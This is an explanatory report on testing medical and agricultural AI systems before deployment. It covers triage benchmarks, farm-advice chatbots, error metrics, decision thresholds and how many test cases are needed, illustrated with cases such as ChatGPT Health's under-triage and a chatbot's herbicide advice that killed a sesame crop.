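# Testing AI systems before they are used in medicine and farming

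## What is tested, and why medicine and farming need it

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI system before its output can affect real patients, farmers or fields, or before its developer widens its use. In medicine, the system might be a chatbot that tells people how soon to see a doctor, or software that reads scans. In farming, it might be a service that recommends fertiliser or forecasts when the rains will begin. The developer wants to know whether people can rely on the system, and for what.

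After release, testing continues as monitoring, which checks a system already in use and picks up faults that appear when the software, its users or their surroundings change. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, suggests in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) using the pre-release work to build a set of tests that can be reused later and to decide which results should trigger a new review. But monitoring finds a fault only after someone has encountered it, and some faults are too harmful to discover that way.

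Both sectors use four broad kinds of system. Image classifiers sort pictures into categories. They might separate harmless moles from suspicious ones, or identify which pest damaged a leaf. Risk predictors estimate the probability of a future event, such as a patient's decline or the start of the monsoon in one district. Advice chatbots answer questions in words, usually with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The fourth kind, agents and machines that act, ranges from software that books appointments to robots that spray weeds. Testers have to check what these systems did as well as what they wrote, and Singapore AISI also checks whether an agent's account of its actions matches the actions.

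### Model and product

A model is the trained AI component on its own, such as an LLM. A product is the whole system people use: the model, the developer's instructions to it, the documents it draws on, the interface and the safeguards.

ChatGPT Health is a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give the public health guidance. One of its safeguards is a "Help is available" banner, with a link to a crisis line, for users who write about suicide. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the banner on vignettes, which are short written patient cases. One described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the same message also included normal laboratory results. Only four of the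 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts ever triggered it. Scoring the underlying model on a medical exam would not have revealed this problem.

Farm advice services have even more parts that can fail. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including a WhatsApp bot that the charity Opportunity International built with two technology partners. The five share a basic design. Speech recognition turns a farmer's spoken question into text, and a translation program puts the text into English. The LLM then writes an answer using documents it looks up for that question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and data on weather or soil. Software translates the answer back into the farmer's language and reads it aloud in a synthetic voice.

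In one case, translation turned a Hindi speaker's "mushraum" (mushroom) into "mosquitoes", and the search returned nothing relevant. Two of the best translation programs translated some spellings of the word for paddy as "money". After an error like this, an LLM can answer the mistranslated question correctly and still not help the farmer.

The interface matters too. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a small deployment of soil sensors on smallholder farms, where farmers had a dashboard for 15 days and then a WhatsApp chatbot for 15 days. Farmers had largely stopped using the dashboard by the second week, but they wrote to the chatbot almost daily. The chatbot always came second, so the order may explain part of the difference.

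A product built on a high-scoring model may still be unsafe. A product can also be safer than the model alone, since a good filter may catch the model's errors. Developers therefore need to test the product in its intended use, which they define by stating what the product is for, who uses it and in what setting.

### From a wrong output to harm

In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes, a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing, has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and asks a chatbot how urgently he needs care. Three physicians had rated the case at the most urgent of four levels, which meant going to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health gave a less urgent recommendation in 15 of 16 responses when the message included only symptoms and history, and in 13 of 16 when it also included measurements. Some responses described the raised carbon dioxide in his blood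 as an early warning, but then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A patient who follows such advice waits a day or two while his breathing may be failing, and no clinician checks the advice before he acts on it.

Triage is sorting patients by urgency, and under-triage is rating a patient as less urgent than they are. ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, but all 64 were about two conditions, asthma and a diabetic emergency, each in two versions. In 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it never under-triaged.

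How the question is asked also affects the measured error rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) put the same four emergency vignettes to six other models. Under-triage was 17% with the original answer format and 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in free text. All the free-text errors were advice to seek care the same day, which the scale counted as one step too low. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their result casts doubt on how far the 52% figure generalises but does not show how that product would behave with real patients.

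Newer chatbots still miss emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three of them rated between 8% and 22% of high-risk respiratory cases as less urgent than they were. Users also can't count on a hesitant tone to warn them of a mistake. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 missed emergencies came with a high confidence rating.

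A wrong answer from an AI system can destroy a farmer's crop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026) that a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in Anhui province, had consulted a chatbot for more than a year, doubtfully at first and then routinely. In July 2026 he asked it about weeds and pests in his sesame, and it produced a complete spraying plan that included fomesafen, a herbicide for soybean fields. The day after he sprayed, the sesame was dying along with the weeds. Agricultural technicians told reporters that spraying fomesafen over a whole field of a crop like sesame is certain to kill it.

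According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, Wu lost 150 mu (about 25 acres) that he had sprayed by drone. He had never noticed the small print above the chat warning that AI output might be wrong. The plan called for the wrong chemical, so a tester who checked only the doses could have passed it.

A wrong planting date does its damage more slowly. Where farming depends on rain, farmers may sow after an early wet spell, then lose the seedlings to a long dry one. In 2026 the India Meteorological Department expected the monsoon to reach Kerala by 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. *When the rains miss Ashar* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) points out that for a farmer without irrigation, such a gap can be the difference between getting a crop and having to buy new seed.

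### The words for measuring errors

A reference answer is the answer or measured outcome that a tester judges the system's output against. In the asthma case, it was the triage level that physicians assigned based on clinical guidelines. For a monsoon forecast, it can be the date when rain gauges recorded the start of the rains.

Testing an AI system's advice requires a reference answer precise enough to act on. "Apply fertilizer appropriately" is hard to mark wrong and doesn't help a farmer. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts it with a usable instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, 21 and 45 days after transplanting. That instruction is right only for a particular crop and place. Experts can also disagree, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels for half of their vignettes.

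Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system catches. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in 31 of its 64 responses to emergency cases, a sensitivity of 48%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly does not flag. ChatGPT Health sent nobody to the emergency department on the vignettes that needed only care at home, so its specificity there was 100%. Testers need both numbers because a system that never sent anyone to the emergency department would also have a specificity of 100%.

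Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right. It is lower when the disease or pest is rarer, even if the system has not changed, because there are fewer real cases to detect and more chances for false alarms. Weather researchers use similar measures. Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, report the probability of detection, which is sensitivity, and the false alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that were wrong.

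Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the triage vignettes gave exact symptom durations and counts of inhaler uses, a level of precision that patients do not provide. In farming, the weather can shift. In 2025 the monsoon came very early to southern India and then stalled for more than two weeks, so historical average dates were a poor guide.

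### Medicine and farming as places to test

Medicine has many resources for testing AI systems. Developers can run a system on hospital records of past patients whose outcomes are already known. Researchers have long run randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. Regulators can demand evidence before a medical device is sold.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on expert studies of eight fields. It finds that strict testing before release, as for drugs and medical devices, gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. For drugs, the experts also saw a possible trade-off between testing before release and monitoring afterwards. A chatbot can reach the public without going through a hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices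 do.

In farming, researchers can treat neighbouring plots differently and weigh each harvest. The International Rice Research Institute did something like this with PaddyMitra, a WhatsApp service for rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo compared its fertiliser advice with farmers' usual practice, keeping other crop management the same, and found that yields were 7% to 12% higher with the advice in three districts. They acknowledge that they had only one season of data.

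A basic difficulty in testing AI for farming is the wait for results. A triage answer can be marked within minutes, but a forecast of when the monsoon will begin can be checked only once a year. Many AI weather models learned from records for 1979 to about 2018, leaving about six later monsoons for a fair test. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) therefore added rain records from 1965 to 1978, which predate the training data. Their results guided the choice of models for a 2025 government programme that sent forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers.

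One season's harvest can be a misleading measure of whether a forecast helped a farmer. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed because a dry spell is possible. If such seed yields less, the harvest may be smaller, even though the farmer was right to insure against a disaster. One season's harvest does not show the losses that the choice would have prevented in other years. The researchers propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions, provided the farmers understand the forecast correctly.

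Local variation makes it harder to apply results from one place in another. The right planting decision depends on soil, irrigation, savings and appetite for risk, much of which the forecaster never sees. Language adds to the difficulty, because the services that Collis and colleagues describe worked fairly readily in English, Hindi and Swahili, but Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar remained difficult. Extension services, which give farmers technical advice, could help check answers locally, but they are short of staff, with fewer than one agent for every 750 farmers in India and every 1,000 in Kenya.

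### Two maps of the tests

The Agency Fund, which supports development projects, first drew up a four-level scheme. Abrol, Chia and colleagues describe it in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. The table uses the newer wording from the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

| Level | Question | Typical methods | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
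| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Reference answers, expert marking, deliberate attempts to provoke failures | AI engineers, with experts in the subject |
| 2. Product | Do people take it up and keep using it? | Usage records, comparisons of two versions | Product managers |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | Surveys, interviews, analysis of conversations | User researchers and behavioural scientists |
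| 4. Impact | Does it improve health, income or other outcomes? | Randomised trials and other comparisons with non-users | Economists and social scientists, ideally independent |

Level 1 has kept its name but now also covers the data and software around the model. The playbook's minimum for this level is 30 to 50 reference items, which is enough to expose common faults but far too few to measure a rare, dangerous one. Levels 2 to 4 mostly need real users, so developers usually test them in a limited pilot before widening the product's use.

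FarmerChat, an advice service from the non-profit Digital Green with about 1.6 million users, has results at most of these levels. It runs on adapted versions of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports that such adaptation raised average recall, the share of correct responses the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one crop benchmark. At level 2, a shorter registration raised completed sign-ups by 21%. At level 3, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on the advice. This is good news only to the extent that the advice is correct, since people also act on bad advice, as Wu did. Randomised trials for level 4 are under way.

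*Beyond the model* (Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues, May 2026) describes three levels for testing AI farm advice. The paper was written for a research institute in CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres. The model level covers reasoning and factual accuracy. The system level covers relevance, usefulness and the user's experience in the field, and the process level covers governance, risk management and the role of human experts. One example comes from Precision Development, which advises farmers by phone. Users of one of its apps kept tapping the text labels for temperature, price and language instead of the icons that worked as buttons, so some had trouble finding those functions.

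The system level in this scheme overlaps with the Agency Fund's product and user levels. This scheme has a separate level for governance, which the Agency Fund's scheme does not number, but none for harvests and incomes. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues for adding process evaluations to the four levels, and the playbook now recommends them throughout. These evaluations check whether the right people are doing the right things in response to the tool. In a clinic, this could mean finding out whether a nurse ever picks up the urgent cases that a chatbot hands over.

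## Which errors to count and how many cases are needed

Before testing a system, a developer has to decide which mistakes matter most, what to compare the system with, and how many cases the test needs. These choices can change whether the system passes. The arithmetic behind them is the same in medicine and farming.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. It gives every mistake equal weight, and a system can score well even if it misses every rare case. If 2% of the plants in a field are diseased, a detector that calls every plant healthy is 98% accurate.

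Accuracy can fall when a model improves. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) corrected a model that underestimated ovarian cancer risk. The correction moved its probabilities closer to the truth but lowered its accuracy score. They warn against judging medical models by accuracy.

Severity weights deal with the first problem, that some errors are worse than others. The medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. The table applies those weights to two invented chatbots that each answer 100 health questions.

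| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 84 |
| Mild errors | 4 | 14 |
| Moderate errors | 3 | 2 |
| Severe errors | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted error score (lower is better) | 100 | 30 |

Chatbot A is more accurate, but its weighted error score is more than three times B's. With less steep weights of 1, 2 and 3, the scores would be 19 and 18. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of models. That stability doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one, so it is safer to publish the number of errors at each severity level alongside the weighted score.

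The ranking of real systems can also change depending on which errors are counted. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* tested symptom checkers and chatbots from 2023 on the cases of 37 emergency patients. ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians on 28 patients and the symptom checker Ada on 23. But ChatGPT's advice was unsafe for eight patients and Ada's for five. A difference of three patients is too small to show which was safer, but the higher agreement rate did not guarantee safe advice.

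Testers also have to look for what an answer leaves out. An error of commission is recommending something harmful or inappropriate, and an error of omission is failing to recommend something that was needed. In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. A marker who checks only the advice given would miss them, so experts have to list the necessary actions before they see any output. For a question about insecticide, the list might include how long to wait before harvest.

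### Choosing a comparator

An error rate means little until the tester compares it with what would happen without the system. The alternative could be taking no action, following the advice people get today, or consulting a typical professional or the best one.

In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020) tested a free app that diagnoses diseases and pest damage from a cassava plant's leaves. The app and 60 people in Tanzania judged the same 170 photographs.

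| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained on cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Extension officers with training | 49% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Extension officers without training | 32% |
| Farmers with training | 23% |
| Farmers without training | 12% |

The 2020 app is not good enough to replace a specialist, but it is a large improvement for a farmer who would otherwise guess. The 2018 version also did better than the farmers, though no better than a trained extension officer.

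The specialists' lead may be partly due to the reference answers, which came from experts at the institute where the trained researchers worked. Specialists also make mistakes. Mrisho and colleagues checked two experts' visual diagnoses against laboratory tests for the viruses and found them correct for about 95% of plants for cassava mosaic disease and 81% for brown streak disease.

Doing nothing is sometimes worse than following an AI system's advice. Wu and colleagues judged that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with at most 24.6% for the AI systems. But the sesame farmer in Anhui would have been better off with no advice.

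*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with NHS 111, the National Health Service's online symptom checker, which is the advice available to many patients in Britain today. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. NHS 111 sent four, and told the fifth patient, who had a dangerous eye condition, to speak to a nurse by phone. But it handled every non-emergency correctly, while both chatbots recommended more urgent care than needed for a kidney infection. The chatbots therefore look better than NHS 111 if missed emergencies matter most, but worse if the main worry is crowded hospitals. Five emergencies are too few to settle which is better.

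### What an alarm means when disease is rare

A leaf-disease detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% would raise mostly false alarms in a place where 2% of plants are diseased. Out of 10,000 plants, 200 would be diseased, and the detector would flag 190 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,800 healthy plants, which is 490. Only 190 of its 680 alarms, or about 28%, would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of diseased and healthy leaves, 95% of its alarms would be right.

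Hughes, Reed and McRoberts (2020), in *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts*, consider one crop-disease forecaster at three levels of disease. Its sensitivity is 83.3% and its specificity 84.4%. About 22% of its warnings are right where 5% of crops need treatment, 75% where 36% do, and 97% where 85% do. Its all-clears become less reliable as disease becomes more common, and more than half are wrong at the highest level.

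A detector with many false alarms can still be worth using if a missed outbreak does much more harm than a false alarm.

### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose that spraying a field costs 20, an outbreak in an unsprayed field loses 200, and spraying always prevents the loss. Leaving the field unsprayed then costs 200 × p on average, where p is the probability of an outbreak. This equals the cost of spraying when p is 20/200, or 10%, so the farmer should spray when p is above 10%. If spraying prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 20%.

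Net benefit uses the threshold to put correct alarms and false alarms on one scale:

**Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)**

TP is the number of true positives (correct alarms), FP the number of false positives (false alarms), and n the number of cases. At a threshold p of 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct alarm. This matches the costs, because a correct alarm saves 180 (the loss of 200 minus 20 for the spray) and a false one wastes 20. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this ratio to an exchange rate. They recommend a system only if its net benefit is higher than that of acting on every case and that of acting on none.

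Suppose the detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity checks 1,000 fields, of which 2% will have an outbreak. It gives 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, for a net benefit of about 0.014. Spraying no fields scores 0, and spraying all of them scores about −0.089. The detector is worth using even though 72% of its alarms are false.

The next table applies the same invented costs to Hughes and colleagues' forecaster. It shows the total cost of spraying and lost crops for 1,000 fields.

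| Fields heading for an outbreak | Warnings that are right | Spray none | Spray all | Follow the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,500 |
| 36% | 75% | 72,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 85% | 97% | 170,000 | 20,000 | 43,000 |

The forecaster is the cheapest choice where most of its warnings are wrong. It is a poor choice where nearly all of them are right, because outbreaks there are common and spraying is cheap, so missing one outbreak in six costs far more than spraying every field.

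Real spraying decisions also weigh the cost of the spray against the crop it saves. For stripe rust in wheat, *Role of Fungicide Applications on the Integrated Management of Wheat Stripe Rust* reports that spraying starts to pay when roughly 10% to 35% of leaves are infected. These thresholds are based on the share of leaves infected rather than the probability of an outbreak. They would be higher if they also included damage to wildlife or growing resistance to the chemical.

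In medicine, people disagree more about how serious each kind of error is. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery for an ovarian tumour. Choosing advanced surgery when the risk of cancer is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient with cancer. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so the researchers calculated net benefit across that range.

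At the 10% risk threshold, the model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. This small difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure

If a system fails in a share f of all cases, its chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. So if testers see no failures in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A hundred cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3%, and showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same thing takes about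 4,700 cases.

Drug researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* set out to follow 1,250 patients who received the painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. The Center for Global Development sets a minimum of 30 to 50 reference items. Even with no failures on those items, the true failure rate could be as high as 10% for 30 items or 6% for 50.

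The rule also assumes that testers would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. A tester who never checks for omissions will record few failures.

A random sample may include too few of the cases where mistakes are most dangerous. If one health question in 50 is about an emergency, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60. Even if the system handles all 60 correctly, its failure rate on emergencies could still be as high as 5%. Testers can add more of them, as long as they report the results for emergencies separately.

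### Why variants of one case add little

Testers often turn a small set of cases into a larger one by changing details such as the patient's sex or insurance. A system tends to get all the variants of a case right or all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of separate cases. Dividing the number of variants by the design effect gives the number of separate cases that would be equally informative. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of variants of each case and r is the correlation between their results. It ranges from 1 when r is 0, so that each variant counts as a separate case, to m when r is 1, so that all the variants of a case count as one.

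Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health's triage on 16 variants of each of 60 vignettes, which gave 960 answers. If the correlation r between answers to the same vignette were 0.5, the design effect would be 8.5, and the 960 answers would be worth about 113 independent ones. The vignettes were 30 scenarios in two versions each, and grouping the answers by scenario would cut the figure to about 58. Writing more variants would barely help, because with r at 0.5 even an unlimited number of variants of 60 cases would be worth no more than 120 independent answers. Wu and colleagues measured correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 within their own cases, so 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. Ramaswamy and colleagues did allow for this clustering when they calculated their margins of error.

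Translations of a question are also variants of it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent made the margin of error look about half its true size. A developer who translates 100 farming questions into Hindi, Swahili and eight other languages has far less evidence than 1,000 separate questions would give.

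In farming, leaves from the same plant also tend to give similar results, as do fields in the same district. A monsoon forecast that does well in 300 districts in the same year has been shown to work in only one year's weather.

Statistical corrections for clustering need enough separate groups, and *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that even without clustering, the standard formula for margins of error is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions.

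### Systems that answer differently each time

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and its total score can stay the same even when the number of its most serious errors changes. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT sorted the same 150 invented messages from kidney patients twice and got 140 right each time. But it recognised 46 of the 50 emergencies the first time and 49 the second, while its correct answers on non-urgent messages fell from 49 to 46.

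Running each question several times averages out some of this chance variation. In Miller's example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths. Repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds there, because the rest comes from which questions the tester happened to choose.

Repeated runs also help to find dangerous answers. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a tenth of its replies to a certain case, one run has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, and ten runs have a 65% chance. The share of runs that went wrong is more useful than the most common answer, since a patient may see only one reply. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

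### Calibration and subgroups

A spraying threshold of 10% is useful only if outbreaks occur in about one in ten of the fields that the system rates at 10%. A system whose probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way is well calibrated.

Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every risk estimate from a cancer model by ten would leave patients in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably turn down a biopsy he needed.

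Testers can check calibration by plotting predicted risks against what happened. Van Calster and colleagues prefer such plots to a significance test, which can miss poor calibration when the sample is small. In their ovarian cancer example, 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

A system can be well calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups. If it overestimates disease in irrigated fields and underestimates it in dry ones, the two errors can cancel out. Accuracy should also be broken down by group. In field tests on single leaves, Nuru was right for 59% of leaves from plants with mosaic disease but only 21% of those from plants with brown streak, some of which showed no symptoms. Checking six leaves per plant raised the brown streak figure to 73%. The 2018 version scored 30% on one phone model and 54% on another.

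Results for small subgroups are very uncertain. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference in under-triage between Black and white patients. But their data were consistent with anything from a rate 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher, so they could not conclude that the system treated both groups equally. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies within subgroups. If a system has no failures in 3,000 cases, but only 100 of those cases are in Bhojpuri, its failure rate for Bhojpuri speakers could still be as high as 3%.

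### Fixing pass marks in advance

A developer who sees the results before setting the pass mark can usually choose one that the system meets. A useless system with a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure has a 64% chance of looking good on at least one of 20 independent measures. Ramaswamy and colleagues guarded against this by naming eight hypotheses beforehand and correcting for the number of tests, and only one effect remained significant. Software such as *evalci* (2026) makes the same kind of correction across every comparison between models and estimates how many questions a test needs.

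A round number can be a poor pass mark even when the developer sets it early. Van Calster and colleagues argue that requiring a sensitivity of at least 90%, for example, has no basis in the decision at hand. The same 90% can imply very different judgments about how harmful a missed case is, depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the system gives.

It is better to start from the decision. For programmes against intestinal worms, *Assessment of the required performance* starts from the infection level at which a programme would change its approach, then works back to the sensitivity, specificity and sample size that a diagnostic test would need. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) set the range of thresholds for judging its classifier beforehand, at 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts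 as 19 times worse than an unnecessary referral, and at 30%, about 2.3 times worse.

For the hypothetical spraying detector, a written plan might require a higher net benefit than both spraying everything and spraying nothing, at every threshold from 5% to 20%. If the product also gives written or spoken advice, the plan could require zero crop-killing recommendations across 3,000 independent questions and set a separate minimum for each language. Requirements should be stricter where a wrong decision would do more damage and where nobody checks the output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades risk similarly. If the system fails and the developer changes it, the retest needs new cases because the developer has already used the old ones to guide the changes.

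## Tests on medical questions and cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, and testers use it to compare systems. The builders of a medical benchmark must choose the cases, how the system may answer, and who or what marks the answers. The test puts no patient at risk, and a developer can repeat it on every new version of a product. But choices about wording or marking that seem minor can change the result a lot.

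### Why exam scores stopped being informative

The early medical benchmarks came from exams for doctors. MedQA has 12,723 multiple-choice questions in the format of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA has more than 194,000 from Indian postgraduate entrance exams. Both are easy to mark because each question has one correct option. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) reports that Med-PaLM 2, a medical model Google presented in 2023, scored 86.5% on MedQA.

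Leading models have since saturated these tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the remaining differences between them mean little. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish a model that scores 95% from one that scores 96%.

Exam questions also differ from medical practice because the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts and the right answer is on the page. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which models scored well on exam questions about medical images without even receiving the images. The choice of topics is also a problem, since questions about suicide and self-harm make up less than 0.7% of common medical benchmarks, according to research that Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite. They also cite a study in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers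 to 222 patient questions unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old.

In the first version of their paper on the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues checked whether other tests predict safe medical advice. Across 31 models, the NOHARM safety score had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. A correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variation in safety unexplained. MedQA, the only medical exam in the comparison, had no significant correlation with safety. Part of the reason may be that MedQA scores bunch together near the top, so they differ too little between models to predict much.

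### HealthBench and its rubrics

OpenAI released HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) in May 2025 to test open-ended answers. It has 5,000 conversations, most of them between a chatbot and a member of the public or a health worker, and the system under test writes the next reply. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria for marking the reply. In total, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria.

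Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as little as −10 if it describes something harmful. The score is the number of points earned divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and the rubric has these four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get emergency care now | 10 |
| Asks how the parent took the temperature | 5 |
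| Uses plain language | 3 |
| Suggests giving the baby ibuprofen | −8 |

A plainly worded reply that sends the baby to emergency care but also suggests ibuprofen earns 5 of 18 points, or 28%. A reply that asks about the thermometer in plain language and never mentions emergency care earns 8 points, or 44%. The second reply scores higher even though it is probably more dangerous. Rubric scores can hide the same kinds of error as average accuracy, so testers should check the emergency criteria separately.

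OpenAI's o3 model had the highest score, 60%, when HealthBench launched. OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which covers conversations with clinicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on a combination of health tests, GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, performs about as well as the company's most advanced models at the time. By July 2026, every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

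OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own replies to a set of health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with the models' replies, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to refer someone to care. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* gives its highest score as 89.9%.

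These results show progress, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests and sells the product. The physicians who help it evaluate its models' health answers also help it improve those answers, so the models may fit OpenAI's rubrics better than they fit other doctors' expectations. An outside test is therefore stronger evidence.

A trade report by Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, advertises "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks" for OpenAI's healthcare product. To interpret this figure, a hospital would need to know which cases the test included, what counted as unsafe and who decided. Even if the figure applied to everyday use, a clinic that asked 500 questions a week would get about five unsafe answers.

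### How NOHARM turns consultations into a test

NOHARM measures how often a system's medical advice could harm a patient. Wu and colleagues started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. In each, a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a written question about a patient. Three physicians drew cases at random and chose 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. They changed details that did not affect the medical question, such as exact ages and laboratory values, so that nobody could identify the patients.

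Specialists from different institutions then reviewed the cases and added missing details or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of them. A case went into the benchmark only if all its reviewers approved it. The final benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. This process makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it probably also removes questions on which good specialists disagree.

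In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving her drugs to prevent another reaction and then going ahead with a slower infusion. Both plans sound professional, so the tester needs to know which actions were necessary and which were dangerous to mark them.

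The researchers therefore compiled a list of possible actions for every case. They had eight LLMs suggest both good and bad actions, which produced 17,278 suggestions. After merging duplicates and checking the rest by hand, they had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a certain blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

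| Rating | Should the system recommend the action? | Error if the system gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Yes | Omission: mild at 7, moderate at 8, severe at 9 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None |
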